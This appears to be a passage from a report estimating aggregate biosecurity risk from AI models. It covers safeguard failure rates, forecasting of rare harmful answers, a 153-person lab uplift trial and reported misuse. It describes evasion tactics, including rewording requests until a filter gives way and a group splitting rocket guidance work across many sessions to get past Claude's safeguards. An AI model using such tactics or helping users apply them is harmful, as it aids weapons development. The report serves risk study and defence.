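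A company could try to make a certified assistant cover more subjects by training the guide on them. However, each new subject makes more texts probable under the guide, which loosens the limits on those texts. A guide trained on everything would limit dangerous chemistry no more than ordinary writing. Leaving only the dangerous texts out of the guide's training might preserve more of the assistant's range, but a sentence about a dangerous virus looks much like one about a harmless virus. A setting strict enough to reject the dangerous sentence would probably reject many harmless ones too.

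## How single failures add up to total risk

A company that keeps its model general has to expect it to give some forbidden answers. The aggregate risk, the total expected harm over all requests, users and systems, depends on how many of these answers there are and what people can do with them. Biological weapons are a difficult case because most forbidden answers about them probably cause no harm, but the harm in the worst case could be enormous.

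### Ten thousand attempts

Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 10,000 harmful requests, and people around the world send 10,000 of them. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one request succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9999^{10000} \approx 0.63.$$

The calculation is the same as for the thief who kept rewording a question about the office safe, except that here each request could come from a different person, so closing one account would not help much.

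The expected number of successes is one, even if the failures are not independent. Without independence, however, the chance of at least one success can be anywhere from 0.01% to 100%. If one wording always works, like the phrase that always got past the office's filter, and exactly one of the 10,000 people uses it, a success is certain. If the safeguard fails only when a software fault switches it off for everybody, and the chance of such a fault is one in 10,000, then either all the requests succeed or none do, and the chance of any success is only 0.01%.

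The kind of harm determines whether the expected number of leaks or the chance of at least one leak matters more. If every leaked answer does the same damage, the expected number of leaks is enough to calculate the expected total damage. If the first leak does most of the damage, because its recipient passes the answer on, the chance of at least one leak matters more.

### Predicting failures that a test is too small to find

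A company may test a model on a few thousand requests before release, while its users will send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a way to predict failures that are too rare to show up in the test. (Jones also led the 2024 study that paired a capable model with a compliant one.)

A model that refuses a request once may answer it on another try. The researchers therefore measure each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to it will be harmful. If $n$ requests have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

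$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

If 100,000 requests each have an independent one in 20,000 chance of producing harmful information, the chance that at least one does is over 99%, even though a tester who tried any one of them would almost always get a refusal.

Much of the danger often comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$ it roughly follows the rule

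$$-\log Q(n) = C n^{-k},$$

where they estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest requests in the test. In an invented example, the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-3}$. The exponent has halved, and under the rule it halves again with each further tenfold increase. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then have a probability of $10^{-1.5}$, or about 3%, and the riskiest in 100,000 would have a probability of $10^{-0.75}$, or about 18%. A company could test 1,000 such requests, see no harmful answers, and then release a model that fails almost one time in five on some request.

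To check the method, the team generated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tried to predict the riskiest from small samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. When the team used 1,000 requests to forecast the chance of at least one failure, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

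This accuracy is useful for deciding whether a failure is likely to be a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-hundred event, but it is too poor to certify a precise limit. The main tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is lower than the probability of a harmful answer of any kind. The method assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model's replies, so the forecast is better suited to many people who each try once than to a skilled attacker who keeps adjusting.

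### From leaked answers to expected harm

Total risk depends on both the number of leaks and the damage they do. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss over $N$ uses is at least $N\alpha\sigma\lambda$, where $\alpha$ is the share of uses by adversaries, $\sigma$ is their chance of success, and $\lambda$ is the minimum loss from each success. They stress that these last three quantities are assumptions and cannot be derived from their theorems about filters.

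For biology, the formula needs a small change. Most people who obtain a forbidden answer about a pathogen will never harm anyone, so the least that a leak can cost is zero, and the bound says only that the loss is at least zero. Using the average cost instead avoids this. That average is roughly the damage an attack would do, $D$, times the amount by which the answer raises the chance of an attack, $\Delta q$:

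$$\text{expected harm} = N\alpha\sigma \times \Delta q \times D.$$

Suppose a model handles a billion requests, one in a million comes from somebody who wants a biological weapon, and 1% of those requests get a forbidden answer. That makes ten forbidden answers. If each answer raises the chance of an attack by one in a million, and an attack would kill 100,000 people, the expected toll is one death. If each answer raises the chance by one in 1,000, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths.

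Both cases have the same safeguards. A company that measures only how often its filter fails learns about $\sigma$ but not $\Delta q$, which depends on the answer's uplift.

### A trial with 153 novices

The largest published attempt to measure uplift in a real laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the separate safety filters switched off. The trial therefore approximates a situation in which the filters never stop anything.

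The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless stand-in for the virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a stocked inventory themselves.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
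| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The group with models did slightly worse on the core tasks, but chance could easily explain the difference. Its success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chances of success by about three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

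Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models raised the chance of completing a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit and are fairly good evidence against a very large one for the average novice with these models.

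Participants often found the models disappointing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the group with models came to believe somewhat less in their usefulness, while the group without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

The trial was too small to answer the question, mainly because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out steps a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

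### Bad advice and better models

The models of mid-2025 may have failed to help because laboratory work requires practice that text can't replace, or because their advice was wrong. The reason affects how likely newer models are to help, since they can improve on bad advice much more easily than they can give a novice manual skill.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the core tasks. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 participants with models who requested materials had requested the right ones, but many had also requested and used wrong ones. Only 29 went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

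If all 60 participants had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan may also have been better at the practical work. Still, bad planning explains a good part of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. These models also handle badly written questions better.

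Other evidence from 2026 also suggests that models help novices with work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites Zhang, Knight and colleagues' finding that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. The gap between this result and that of the laboratory trial suggests that physical work remains an obstacle, although the two studies used different tasks.

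No comparable laboratory trial of late-2026 models seems to have appeared. The 2025 trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which draws on experience running that trial, calls for new studies of how much models help experts. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect.

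### What companies have seen

Reports of misuse give some idea of how many people seek harmful information from AI systems. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that "hundreds" of users had asked ChatGPT the previous summer how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI said most of the requests concerned poisons, according to Pearl's (2026) summary of the investigation, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers accurate.

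ChatGPT had several hundred million weekly users at the time, so hundreds of people would be about one user in a million. This is only a rough estimate of $\alpha$, because it counts the people the company noticed, and some of them may have been curious or writing fiction. OpenAI banned the users but, according to the Journal, did not notify the authorities. The company said it refers such requests to the police when it considers the danger credible and real. Pearl describes no attack that followed from the answers.

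Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including possible biological misuse. In one case, also described in ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), the safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that might have led to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not determine whether the research had a legitimate purpose. Such a case is hard to include in a calculation of total risk, because the refusal may have prevented a step towards a weapon or mistakenly delayed useful science.

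The same report describes a clearer failure of the safeguards, though with conventional weapons. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and split the work across many sessions to hide its purpose. The safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

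As far as Anthropic knows, the leaked answers in this case did not produce a working weapon, because engineering and testing were still difficult. But they left the group with software it could keep after a ban. The group also benefited from being able to ask a new question after each setback, so a single leaked answer can be a poor unit for measuring harm.

Neither company's cases provide a failure rate, because they include only misuse that somebody noticed, and Anthropic chose its examples for being notable. Only one of those examples, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give this assurance for today's models.

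### Barriers outside the model

Someone who learns how to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to release it. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether the requested sequence matches a known dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of mastering the laboratory work, a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 10% chance of releasing the pathogen effectively. If these chances are independent, one attacker in 10,000 completes an attack. A leaked answer that doubles the chance of mastering the laboratory work to 2% adds another one in 10,000. If better screening has already cut the chance of getting the materials from 10% to 1%, the same answer adds only one in 100,000. The screening makes each leak a tenth as harmful, even though the AI system's filter has not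 improved.

If the model helps with more than one step, its effects multiply, so an assistant that doubled the chance of success at each of the three steps would make an attack eight times as likely. If suppliers work alone, screening also has the weakness of a stateless filter, because a customer refused by one company can go to another. It works better if all suppliers screen their orders and tell one another about suspicious customers.

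Unlike a company's filter, an outside barrier does not depend on where the attacker got the information. Screening DNA orders, for example, can stop somebody who used a downloaded model, a textbook or their own training. Other measures, such as detecting an outbreak early and producing vaccines quickly, reduce the damage $D$ after an attack. False refusals can increase $D$, because a filter that slows down outbreak researchers could make an epidemic larger. Amer and colleagues ask policymakers to weigh the harm from withheld answers alongside the harm from leaked ones.

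The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to estimate how all these factors combine. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The participants estimated the chance that human action, including a laboratory accident, would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

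| What the forecasters were considering | Median chance of such an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Before the results of the 2025 trial | 0.3% |
| After the results | 0.2% |
| If a later trial found success rates of 5% without models and 25% with them | 0.7% |

Most of the group had expected models to help more than they did, but the results changed their estimates of the danger only slightly. They also thought that a fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success would only about double the risk of an outbreak. That makes sense if novices are only one source of the danger and other barriers still stop most of them.

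These estimates are opinions, and they varied widely. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. But even a small change in the estimate can mean many more deaths. If every such outbreak killed 100,000 people, a chance of 0.7% rather than 0.3% would mean 400 more expected deaths in a single year.

### When a rare leak outweighs many common ones

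Some people conclude from the trial that leaked answers matter little as long as the other barriers hold. The evidence supports this for novices using mid-2025 models. The participants had unfiltered models, a stocked laboratory and eight weeks, but 73 of the 77 did not complete the core tasks. They would have had far less help from models with a filter that leaked one answer in 1,000.

By contrast, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. As the trial showed, people can receive guidance and still fail. But for a large enough disaster, even a very small increase in the chance of success would matter. If 1,000 leaked answers each enable a $1,000 fraud, the total loss is $1 million. A single leaked answer that adds a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion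 outbreak has the same expected cost.

This argument relies on a one-in-a-million chance, which nobody can measure with 153 people. The trial doesn't show that the chance is zero, but people who fear it can't show that it is as high as one in a million rather than one in a billion. Because $D$ is so large, the answer depends almost entirely on a guess at this chance.

Even if the fear is justified, an imperfect filter is still worth having. If leaks are about equally useful, the expected harm the model adds is proportional to their number, so preventing nine leaks in ten removes about nine-tenths of that harm. Better DNA screening could remove a similar share, and it would also reduce the risk from people who never used the model. A company that treats every leak as equally intolerable may spend its effort blocking the last few harmless answers when other measures would prevent more harm.

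The speed at which models change is a stronger reason for strong safeguards on current models than any estimate of $\Delta q$. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, when newer models were already available. GovAI recommends repeating such trials about every six months and advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.
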